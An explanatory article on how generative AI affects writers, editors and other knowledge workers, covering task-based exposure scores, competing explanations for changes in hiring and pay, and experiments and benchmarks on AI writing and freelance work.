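# Generative AI, skills shortages and changing roles in writing, editing and other knowledge work

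## What writers, editors and other knowledge workers do, and how AI's reach is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, such systems have become able to draft, edit, translate and summarise, which publishers, agencies and companies previously paid people to do. Writers and editors are knowledge workers, people whose paid work mainly produces information, analysis or text. Other knowledge workers include journalists, translators, lawyers, programmers and market researchers.

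Researchers and employers disagree about whether these jobs will shrink, change or grow. They also disagree about whether there is a skills shortage, in which vacancies stay open because too few applicants have the required skills. Much of the evidence in these debates treats a job as a set of tasks and relies on exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could do or speed up substantially.

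### Three jobs as bundles of tasks

A copywriter writes text that sells or explains something, such as advertisements, product pages and newsletters. The copywriter starts with a client's brief and often has to find out what the client left out of it. The copywriter then reads about the product and its competitors, perhaps interviews an engineer or a customer, and drafts several versions. After the client comments, the copywriter cuts and reorders the text. Someone also has to check that the claims about the product are true, and the copywriter or the agency is responsible if they are not.

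A copy editor works on another person's draft and does little drafting and hardly any interviewing. Much of the work is correcting grammar, spelling and punctuation and applying the publisher's house style. Copy editors also rewrite unclear sentences, move paragraphs, check names, figures and quotations against their sources, and ask the author about anything that seems wrong or inconsistent.

A market research analyst surveys or interviews customers, collects data, does the calculations and writes the report. Drafting takes up part of the week, but the client mainly pays for the analyst's judgement about what the numbers mean, and will hold the analyst responsible if that judgement proves wrong.

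A task is a single unit of work, such as drafting a paragraph or checking a quotation. A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer or client expects from one person. Economists study tasks because a new technology rarely affects every part of a job at once. For example, a language model can correct punctuation in all three jobs but cannot bear liability for a false claim. Studying work by task is older than generative AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) traces the approach to research by the economist David Autor and colleagues on how computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in many others.

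A job can survive the loss of one of its tasks. Copy editors used to mark corrections by hand on paper, and a typesetter keyed them in. Once manuscripts became computer files, copy editors typed the corrections themselves, and their job continued after marking up paper had largely disappeared. Typesetters lost more, because keying text had been most of their job. How much a worker loses therefore depends on how much of the role the task made up. Some roles amount to a single task, such as that of a freelance proofreader whom clients hire only to correct language.

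### Building an exposure score

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built the score that most later work draws on. They began with the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The version they used listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations.

They then had people and the language model GPT-4 judge the tasks. Would access to a language model cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality? "Equal quality" meant that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. That is a lenient standard for editing, since part of a copy editor's value lies in catching errors that the client would never have noticed. Each task received one of three scores:

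- 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time;
- 0.5 if halving it would take additional software built on top of the model;
- 0 if neither would do it.

The last step was to average the task scores for each occupation, counting tasks that O\*NET lists as core twice as much as supplemental ones. An occupation's exposure is the sum of *w* × *s* over its tasks, where *s* is a task's score, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to one.

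The copy editor below is invented to show the arithmetic; the tasks, judgements and hours come from no database.

| Task | Could AI halve the time at equal quality? | Score | Share of working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar, spelling and punctuation | Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 | 35% |
| Rewrite and reorder unclear passages | Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 | 15% |
| Check names, figures and quotations | Only with software that can reach the sources | 0.5 | 25% |
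| Apply house style in the publisher's system | Only with software connected to that system | 0.5 | 10% |
| Settle queries with the author and sign off the text | No | 0 | 15% |

The scores add up to 3, so the simple average over five tasks is 0.6. If the first, third and fifth tasks are core and count double, the average is 4.5 divided by 8, or about 0.56. Weighting the tasks by working hours, as several newer indices do, gives 0.675.

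These figures don't measure how much of the job will disappear or how much time will be saved. The two tasks that a chatbot can speed up take half of this copy editor's week. If AI halved the time they take, it would free a quarter of the week, and the software for checking and house style would free another 17.5 per cent. The same manuscripts would still take the copy editor more than half the original hours.

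The weight of 0.5 given to tasks that need extra software has a large effect on the result. The simple average for the copy editor falls to 0.4 with a weight of zero and rises to 0.8 with a weight of one. Mouchel and colleagues varied the weight in the same way for the 2023 scores across the whole US workforce and counted the people in occupations with exposure above 0.5. They found 5.5 million with a weight of zero, 36.2 million with the usual 0.5 and 74.1 million with a weight of one. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because it expresses how much credit to give today for tools that nobody has yet built.

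The judgements behind the scores are also uncertain. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 66 per cent of the ratings that feed the half-weighted score. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the method. Ratings also vary with the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and about occupations that mix mental and physical work. They agreed more on purely linguistic work, so scores for drafting and correcting text are probably more reliable than scores for managing a newsroom.

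With those reservations, the 2023 results put about 80 per cent of US workers in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations where at least half were. Exposure tended to be higher in occupations that rely on writing or programming skills and lower in those that rely on science or critical thinking.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Capability scores go out of date, and a three-year-old score can be too high or too low. The raters in 2023 had in mind the models then available through ChatGPT, which could not use a browser and a spreadsheet on a user's behalf. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate the tasks again, this time assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. They gave the models news and research passages about each task, and fitted one version of the index to records of actual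 AI use. In that version, the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, plausibly because much of what needed extra software in 2023 no longer does. The score for court reporters, who work in real time in a courtroom, fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use the company's records to calculate what they call observed exposure. They match Claude conversations and automated traffic from business software to O\*NET tasks. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. Fully automated use receives full weight and collaborative use half weight, and the average for the occupation reflects the time spent on each task.

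Suppose people leave grammar correction entirely to Claude, work with it to rewrite unclear passages, and seldom use it for the other three tasks in the table. The copy editor's observed exposure is then (0.35 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.425, compared with 0.675 when exposure is measured by capability.

Real occupations show wider gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, the field where people use Claude most, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, while observed exposure was 33 per cent. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps to limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checking. The gap also arises because Claude's records don't include work that an editor does with ChatGPT or with a tool inside the publisher's own system, so observed exposure is a low estimate of AI use across the economy. It is also not an independent check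 on the capability scores, because a task that the 2023 raters ruled out can never count as observed.

The weighting distinguishes automating use, in which AI does the task in place of the worker, from complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, in which the worker still does the task and AI makes them more productive. For the latest release of its Economic Index, in June, Anthropic (2026) classed a conversation as automated when the user contributed little beyond the request. Examples include "Translate this document" and a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual.

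In the second example, a person who asks for an edit, reads the result and sends it back with an objection is doing a fair part of an editor's job, yet the conversation is classified as automation. The same task can also be classified differently depending on the product. When people produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat or its office tool Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, the median session had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Whether AI automates a piece of writing or complements the writer therefore depends partly on how people choose to work, and cannot be determined in advance from a list of tasks.

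Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 answers to usage records. The estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. The respondents used Claude regularly and nearly a third worked in computing, so their answers are a poor guide to what the average copy editor would report.

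### What exposure leaves open

Even a perfect exposure score would not predict employment, because it leaves out demand. Suppose AI cuts the hours a copy editor needs for each manuscript by 40 per cent. Total paid hours also fall by 40 per cent if publishers send the same number of manuscripts, but they stay the same if editing becomes cheaper and publishers respond by sending two-thirds more. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that the effect on jobs depends on this response, on how far the technology automates the work and on whether new tasks appear.

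Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish AI use that replaces workers from use that helps them, so a high score can reflect either. The scores are also based on a fixed set of tasks for each occupation, but employers rewrite jobs as the technology spreads. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, find that exposure changes within occupations as employers do this.

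There is little evidence so far that exposure to AI predicts job loss. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, sorted US occupations by a score derived from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Writing and editing rank among the most exposed occupations on that score. Employment and wages in the high-scoring occupations grew overall between 2019 and 2024, but more than half of that period came before ChatGPT, and growth across a broad group can hide a decline in one trade. Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was slightly lower in more exposed occupations, by 0.6 points for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The 2023 capability score on its own showed no relationship with projected growth.

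To test whether AI has had an effect, many researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a highly exposed group with the change in a less exposed one over the same period. If job advertisements fall by 20 per cent in exposed occupations and by 12 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which would not be true if, for example, a slump in advertising hurt copywriters more than cooks. Massenkoff and McCrory used the method to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of US workers with unemployment among those with no observed exposure. The change in the gap since ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from zero, in a test that could have detected a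 difference of about one percentage point.

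## Four explanations of what AI is doing to this work

Exposure scores cannot show whether jobs will shrink, so people who study or employ writers, editors and other knowledge workers need other explanations for the changes. Some say AI is replacing the work. Others say employers are rebuilding roles around expertise, the knowledge or skill that a task requires and that few people have. Employers' bodies and skills agencies tend to blame a lack of skills, and sceptics attribute most of the change to causes other than AI. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a magazine might cut its copy desk because print advertising has collapsed, and then use AI to manage without one.

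### AI replaces the work

AI can take work from people who write better than it does, because buyers don't always need the best text available. A shop buying a product page, for example, needs text that will sell the product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a copywriter's good page is worth $200 to the shop and AI's adequate one is worth $150. If the copywriter charges $120, the shop is $80 better off. If it uses AI, which costs almost nothing, it is nearly $150 better off. The copywriter would have to charge less than about $50 to win the contract.

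We can infer a shrinking trade from one lost contract only if cheaper text doesn't bring in enough new orders to keep writers as busy as before, and if AI can do most of the new work that appears.

The journalist Brian Merchant has collected accounts from workers in this position for the series *AI Killed My Job*. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) covers the instalment on copywriting, in which 12 professionals explain how AI writing tools devastated their careers. One had expected a full career and had been able to give other people jobs, but was now editing AI-written text, work that was less skilled and less respected. Because Merchant sought out people whom AI had harmed, the accounts show how replacement happens but not how common it is.

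Merchant blames employers more than the technology. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast interview, he says employers have for centuries used new machines as leverage to deskill jobs and make workers less secure. On this view, a client can push down a copywriter's rate by pointing to AI, whether or not the AI text is as good. In another interview, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, where he is journalist-in-residence, Merchant sees "a wide gulf" between what technology chiefs predict and what is happening.

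The best-known forecast of this kind came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In the article's scenario, companies stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own. The article's examples of work for agents include copy editing. Beginners would suffer first, because companies can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone.

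Past technologies also destroyed jobs, but people found others. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that AI is different because it is a "general labor substitute for humans". According to Ojha's summary of the essay in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, AI can also do the kinds of cognitive work that would normally make up the new jobs. If so, a copywriter who retrained as a market research analyst would have to compete with AI again.

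In *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (March 2026), Tufts University's research group Digital Planet forecasts that 57 per cent of US writers' and authors' jobs will be at risk within two to five years, the highest share of any occupation. It argues that AI which helps workers also displaces them, because if each writer produces more, an employer can get the same output from fewer writers. Digital Planet deliberately left new jobs out of the forecast, so the 57 per cent is not an estimate of the net change.

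Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei as Anthropic's head of economics, disputes the replacement forecast. He argues that AI's abilities are too uneven for it to take over whole jobs. The O\*NET database contains no occupation in which people use Claude for every task, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment due to AI by the summer of 2027. But McCrory accepts that hiring of young people has softened in the most exposed roles.

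### Whether cheaper text means less work

Whether faster writers mean fewer writers, as Digital Planet claims, depends on the price elasticity of demand for text. Suppose AI halves both the hours an article takes and its price. If the elasticity is *e*, clients buy 2^*e* times as many articles. Each takes half the time, so total hours are multiplied by 2^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Articles bought | Total hours, if labour is the only cost | Total hours, if labour is half the cost |
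|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | down 42% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged | down 33% |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% | down 23% |

The second and third columns assume that labour is the only cost of an article, that the writer or agency passes the whole saving on to the client, and that every article still needs a person. The elasticity also has to stay the same over a large fall in price.

These assumptions favour the writer. In the last column, labour is only half the cost, and the rest goes on things like management, design and distribution. Halving the hours then lowers the price by only a quarter, and demand would need an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep total hours steady. If labour is the only cost but clients publish a third of the articles without any human help, the 41 per cent gain in total hours at an elasticity of 1.5 becomes a loss of about 6 per cent.

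Demand for some kinds of text is probably more elastic than demand for others. A company needs only so many pages about its returns policy, however cheap they become. But the same company might pay to translate thousands of customer reviews, which would have been too expensive before.

In May 2026 Amodei made the case for high elasticity by invoking the Jevons paradox, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who saw that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei argued that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. In the formula, 10 then replaces 2, and total hours more than triple at an elasticity of 1.5 but fall by 68 per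 cent at 0.5. The more time AI saves, the more the outcome depends on how elastic demand is.

The main difficulty with this argument is that it takes time for clients to discover new uses for cheap text and for workers to move to where the demand is. Amodei said in the same discussion that AI was moving faster than any earlier technology and might cause a big disruption. Lichtenberg adds that individuals can lose out even when the market as a whole grows. If cheaper legal services bring in more clients, the partners of a law firm gain, but first-year associates may still lose their document review work.

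Lichtenberg reports that by June Amodei was again warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's economists have since published three scenarios for the next four years. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), in one scenario AI's impact resembles that of the internet, and in another it resembles the internet and electricity arriving together. The third has no historical precedent. White-collar workers face the most disruption in the scenario with the strongest growth, and the economists think the next year or two could show which scenario the economy is following.

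### Roles are rebuilt around expertise

In the calculation of hours, an hour of proofreading counts the same as an hour of restructuring. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the difference between such tasks determines who gains and who loses. Their model's two main assumptions are that people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that each worker has to do every task in the job that a machine does not.

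Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the model. Computers took over much of the routine work of both. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their real hourly pay in the United States rose by 39 per cent, while their number fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their pay fell by 13 per cent and their number grew by 175 per cent.

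The same reasoning applies to editors. An editor might spend 40 per cent of the week proofreading, 30 per cent checking facts and 30 per cent restructuring manuscripts. On an invented scale of expertise, proofreading rates 2, checking 3 and restructuring 5, so the job averages 3.2.

- If AI takes over the proofreading, the average for the remaining work rises to 4. The editor spends the whole week on harder tasks, gets through more of them and can earn more. Fewer people are suited to the job.
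- If AI takes over the restructuring, the average falls to about 2.4. Anyone who can check facts and proofread can now do the whole job, so more people compete for it and pay falls.

The outcome also depends on who loses the task. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. A proofreading tool could therefore raise a senior editor's pay and lower an assistant's. They expect the same split in software, where AI relieves senior engineers of routine coding but takes over the main work junior engineers had to offer.

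If everyone in a job must already be able to do its hardest task, as the model assumes, removing an easy task disqualifies nobody. In practice, entry would narrow where publishers used to hire beginners for the easy tasks and teach them the rest. Autor and Thompson see this as a problem for employers, because they cannot all hire people trained elsewhere. If AI removes entry-level work in many occupations, they expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar arrangements to provide the training.

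#### What the model predicts for jobs and pay

The formal version assumes that machines take over the tasks that need the least expertise first. As long as some expert tasks remain out of reach, each advance makes the experts more productive and raises their pay. Once machines can do even the hardest task in the job, only generic work that anyone can do is left, and pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. An editor could therefore gain from AI for years and then lose badly, even if the technology keeps developing in the same direction. The replacement and expertise explanations differ here mainly on how much of the expert work AI will take over and how fast. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work in jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

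To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 US occupations around 1980 with those in 2018. They inferred how much expertise a task required from its description, assuming that rare words tied to a particular field indicate specialised knowledge. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed expert tasks. Separately from the change in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

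If AI takes over proofreading, both effects should therefore reduce the number of editors. If it takes over restructuring, editors' pay should fall, but the two effects on employment oppose each other, so the model alone does not determine whether there will be more or fewer jobs.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for falling employment. They assume that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1. If it is lower, the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because few people could do the harder work. The rise in the clerks' pay is evidence against this explanation, since a fall in demand for clerks would normally lower wages as well as employment.

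Most of this evidence is older than generative AI. Klein Teeselink and Carey ran a more recent test using job postings from 39 countries. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports their finding that jobs in which AI could do the lower-skill tasks offered slightly higher wages in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. That agrees with the model.

Two further limits matter for writers and editors. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that licensing rules, as well as technology, decide who may do a job. Doctors can use these rules to keep newcomers out even if AI makes diagnosis easier, but anyone may call themselves an editor, so editors' pay is less protected. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note that most models of this type assume full employment and that displaced workers move straight into other work. Such models can predict lower pay but not the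 unemployment that Amodei fears.

#### How the Tufts forecast uses the model

Digital Planet's figure of 57 per cent comes from the same research. Digital Planet first estimated how far AI already automates each task from records of Claude and Copilot use, assuming that the most vulnerable tasks were 25 per cent automated. It then projected each task's automation forward along an S-shaped curve, so that a task that is 1 per cent automated today reaches 60 per cent and one at 25 per cent reaches 98 per cent. Finally, it put the resulting changes in expertise and in the number of tasks into Autor and Thompson's equation for employment.

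A single percentage makes the result look much more certain than it is. Digital Planet chose the size of the step along the curve, and its methodology does not fix how many years that step represents, although the headline gives two to five. The equation describes changes over almost four decades. Autor and Thompson's predictions are also relative to the average for the whole economy, and an occupation that grows more slowly than average need not shrink. Across all occupations, Digital Planet estimates that 2.7 million to 19.5 million US jobs are at risk, depending on how fast employers adopt AI.

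### Missing skills are the obstacle

Employers' bodies and skills agencies often say that companies have the tools but too few people who can use them well. In this account, AI is good enough to be worth using, but its users need to know what to ask for and when the answer is wrong. If existing staff lack that ability too, there is a skills gap as well as a skills shortage. Companies then get little from their software and leave vacancies open, and training would increase both output and employment.

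Good evidence supports the premise that results depend on the user. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a trial in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI assistant. The less skilled entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without the assistant, because they were more likely to act on generic advice that did not suit their business. Better performers picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also finds that people who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it fails.

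An editor needs the same kind of judgement. An AI edit can make a sentence read more smoothly while reversing its meaning, and only someone who checks it against the source will notice. The scarce skills may therefore be editing and AI literacy, which means being able to use AI tools, judge their output and recognise their limits. A publisher can teach staff to write prompts in an afternoon, but editorial judgement takes years of practice.

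Employers in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, expected skills in prompt engineering and legal technology to become considerably more important. The World Economic Forum projects many new jobs, but Digital Planet objects that such projections rest largely on employer surveys. A later section covers what employers report about vacancies and missing skills.

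Supporters of this explanation can also point to the personal computer. SIEPR recounts that American companies spent heavily on computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. In between, companies had to buy enterprise software, reorganise and retrain their workers. Of these changes, only the retraining concerned skills. Training editors will not help a publisher much if it gets little from AI today because its editing system does not connect to the model, or because nobody has decided who is responsible for an AI-edited page.

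Low pay can also look like a skills shortage. When a skill is truly scarce, employers normally bid against each other for the people who have it. A publisher that offers $40,000 for an editor who can earn $55,000 elsewhere will struggle to fill the post because the salary is too low. Employers also have an interest in calling the problem a skills shortage, because publicly funded training saves them money.

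If the expertise explanation is right, people with scarce abilities should also earn more, but vacancies need not stay open, because higher pay can attract enough applicants. People who accept the replacement explanation would add that a shortage of people who can supervise AI will last only until AI needs less supervision.

### Causes other than AI dominate

Sceptics accept that hiring has weakened in many white-collar jobs but dispute that AI is the main reason. Their first argument is that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two studies that SIEPR reviews find that the fall began between March 2022, when the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply, and ChatGPT's release eight months later. A later section examines the payroll data behind this dispute.

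Higher interest rates can hurt beginners in particular, because employers pay to train them now and benefit later. Suppose a trainee editor costs a publisher $20,000 more than the trainee's work is worth in the first year, and brings in $22,000 two years later. That future gain is worth about $21,600 today at an interest rate of 1 per cent, but only about $19,600 at 6 per cent, so at the higher rate the publisher would lose money by hiring the trainee. Experienced editors' work covers their pay immediately, so the same rise in rates affects them less. A fall in junior hiring could therefore look like an effect of AI even at a company that has never used it.

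Two other causes date from the pandemic. Companies that hired too many people in 2020 and 2021 later cut back. Remote work also slows learning on the job, which makes beginners less valuable to employers. Recent evidence in the SIEPR review suggests that, since the pandemic, employers have shifted hiring towards experienced people in occupations suited to remote work. Many of those occupations are also highly exposed to AI, so researchers can easily confuse the effects of remote work and AI.

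Long before ChatGPT, readers and advertisers were leaving printed newspapers and magazines for the internet, and audiences were moving from scheduled television to streaming. Employers in publishing and broadcasting would probably have kept cutting editorial jobs without AI. But a decline that began decades ago cannot by itself explain a sudden change after 2022, and it does not apply to a copywriter who works for software companies.

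Sceptics also distrust the reasons that companies give for layoffs, because a chief executive sounds more forward-looking when citing AI than when admitting to having hired too many people. Digital Planet reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accuses some firms of "AI-washing" layoffs that would have happened anyway, though he accepts that AI displaces some workers. David Sacks, as the White House's AI and crypto czar, went further and called the fear of job losses a "hoax". SIEPR notes that some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up money for AI investment. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work, so their cases fit neither the replacement explanation nor a strict version of the sceptics' explanation.

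The sceptics' case is stronger for 2022 than for later years. The SIEPR paper suggests that factors other than AI plausibly explain the early fall in junior hiring, since the models of that time could do little. By 2024 both the models and their use had advanced a good deal, which makes a direct effect of AI more plausible. The paper judges AI's effect on total employment to be small so far and leaves open how much it has hurt young workers.

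### What each explanation predicts

Falling junior hiring is weak evidence for any one explanation, because replacement, rising interest rates and the loss of simple tasks would all produce it. Pay is more informative, because pay for scarce skills should rise if roles are being rebuilt around expertise or if a lack of skills is the obstacle, but not if AI is replacing the work broadly.

Job advertisements can change in two ways. In hiring reallocation, employers advertise fewer jobs of one kind and more of another. In job redesign, they keep advertising the same kind of job but change its tasks. For each explanation, the table shows what to expect if it were the only one that applied.

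| Explanation | Freelance contracts | Junior hiring | Job advertisements | Pay for scarce skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the work | Fewer contracts and lower rates, first where clients accept adequate text | Falls early, as employers leave vacancies unfilled | Fewer for writers and editors, with the largest falls where AI can do most of the job | Little lasting rise, because AI soon learns the next skill |
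| Roles are rebuilt around expertise | Proofreading-only contracts disappear and expert editing pays more; where AI does the expert part, rates fall and more people compete | Falls where beginners did the simple tasks; can rise where AI removes the need for expertise | Job redesign: the same titles with different tasks and requirements | Rises for expert tasks that AI cannot do; falls for those it can |
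| Missing skills are the obstacle | Clients compete for the few freelancers who use AI well | Holds up for beginners with the right skills | More advertisements ask for AI skills, and vacancies stay open longer | Rises until training catches up |
| Other causes dominate | Follow advertising and marketing budgets, whether or not AI can do the work | Falls after interest rates rise and recovers when they fall | Fall across whole industries, starting before ChatGPT | No change that follows AI's abilities |

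## Whether AI can write and edit to a professional standard

The replacement explanation holds only if clients can use what AI writes without paying someone to redo it. The expertise explanation depends on which tasks AI does well and which people still have to do. Early experiments tested AI on short pieces of writing, and newer ones test it on whole commissions.

### Timed experiments with professionals

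The best-known early experiment used a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and consultants. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks suited to their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts without knowing who had used it. On average, access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent.

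The gap between weaker and stronger writers also narrowed. People with low grades on the first task improved most, while those with high grades kept them and finished sooner. Many participants handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, so weak and strong writers often submitted work of similar quality. An employer who can get that quality from either has less reason to pay more for the stronger writer. But the tasks were short and self-contained, and participants did not have to interview anyone or get precise facts right.

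In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested experts on more specialised text. They gave researchers an abstract for a scientific paper and rewarded them for editing it to a standard that a conference would accept. Either a person or a language model had written the abstract, and only some of the editors knew which. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited versions.

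Reviewers' decisions did not differ by whether AI had written the abstract. Editors who didn't know the source made fewer changes to the AI abstracts, often because they found them more readable. Abstracts with more edits tended to fare differently with reviewers, and careful stylistic editing still improved the AI abstracts' chances. However, the model's task was easier than a science writer's usually is, because people had already selected the findings.

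Hazra and colleagues cite other experiments that, like Noy and Zhang's, found AI help improved quality and speed most for less experienced writers. The Kenyan trial described earlier had the opposite result, probably because the entrepreneurs in it had to judge the AI's advice, while a weak writer can hand in good AI text unchanged.

### Blind comparisons with trained writers

Literary prose is a harder test for AI than a press release. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed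 account of the new passage's intended content.

The MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

In another part of the study, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's works. They left the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate out of the training data. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage; 50 per cent would be a tie.

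| How the model learned the style | Judged on | MFA writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | Writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| From instructions and samples | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Training on the author's complete works | Writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Training on the author's complete works | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

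Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages, such as 8.16 for the MFA writers' judgements of style after the models were trained. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because the judges had to choose one passage from each pair, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, and 8.16 corresponds to the 74 per cent in the table. The same conversion gives the table's figures for models that worked from instructions.

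The MFA writers' initial dislike of the AI passages was strongly related to recognisable features of AI writing, such as a high density of clichés. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions but only 3 per cent of those from the specially trained models. General readers did not mark down text that looked AI-generated in either case. They also hardly agreed about quality, so 57 per cent is an average over very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

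Clients who buy product pages or newsletters usually want to please general readers, so copywriters cannot rely on other writers' higher standards to protect them. But the test left out much of what an author does. The writers did not choose the subject, decide what happened in the passage or use their own style. A 450-word passage is also weak evidence of whether AI could keep a book coherent, which the researchers thought the models of the time could not do.

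The cost comparison also leaves out the work needed to select, arrange and edit the generated text. The median cost of training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The method also requires a body of work by the author, and the researchers argue that copying books to train a model to imitate their author should not count as fair use under US copyright law.

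### Whole freelance projects

Clients usually buy finished jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on such jobs, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if they judge its work at least as good and think a reasonable client would accept it.

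In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The professionals had charged $1,720 for these projects, or 1.2 per cent of the $143,991 they charged for the whole set. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

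Larger budgets and feedback from a second agent explain part of the rise. In the original test, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 for each project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second accepted it or the budget was spent.

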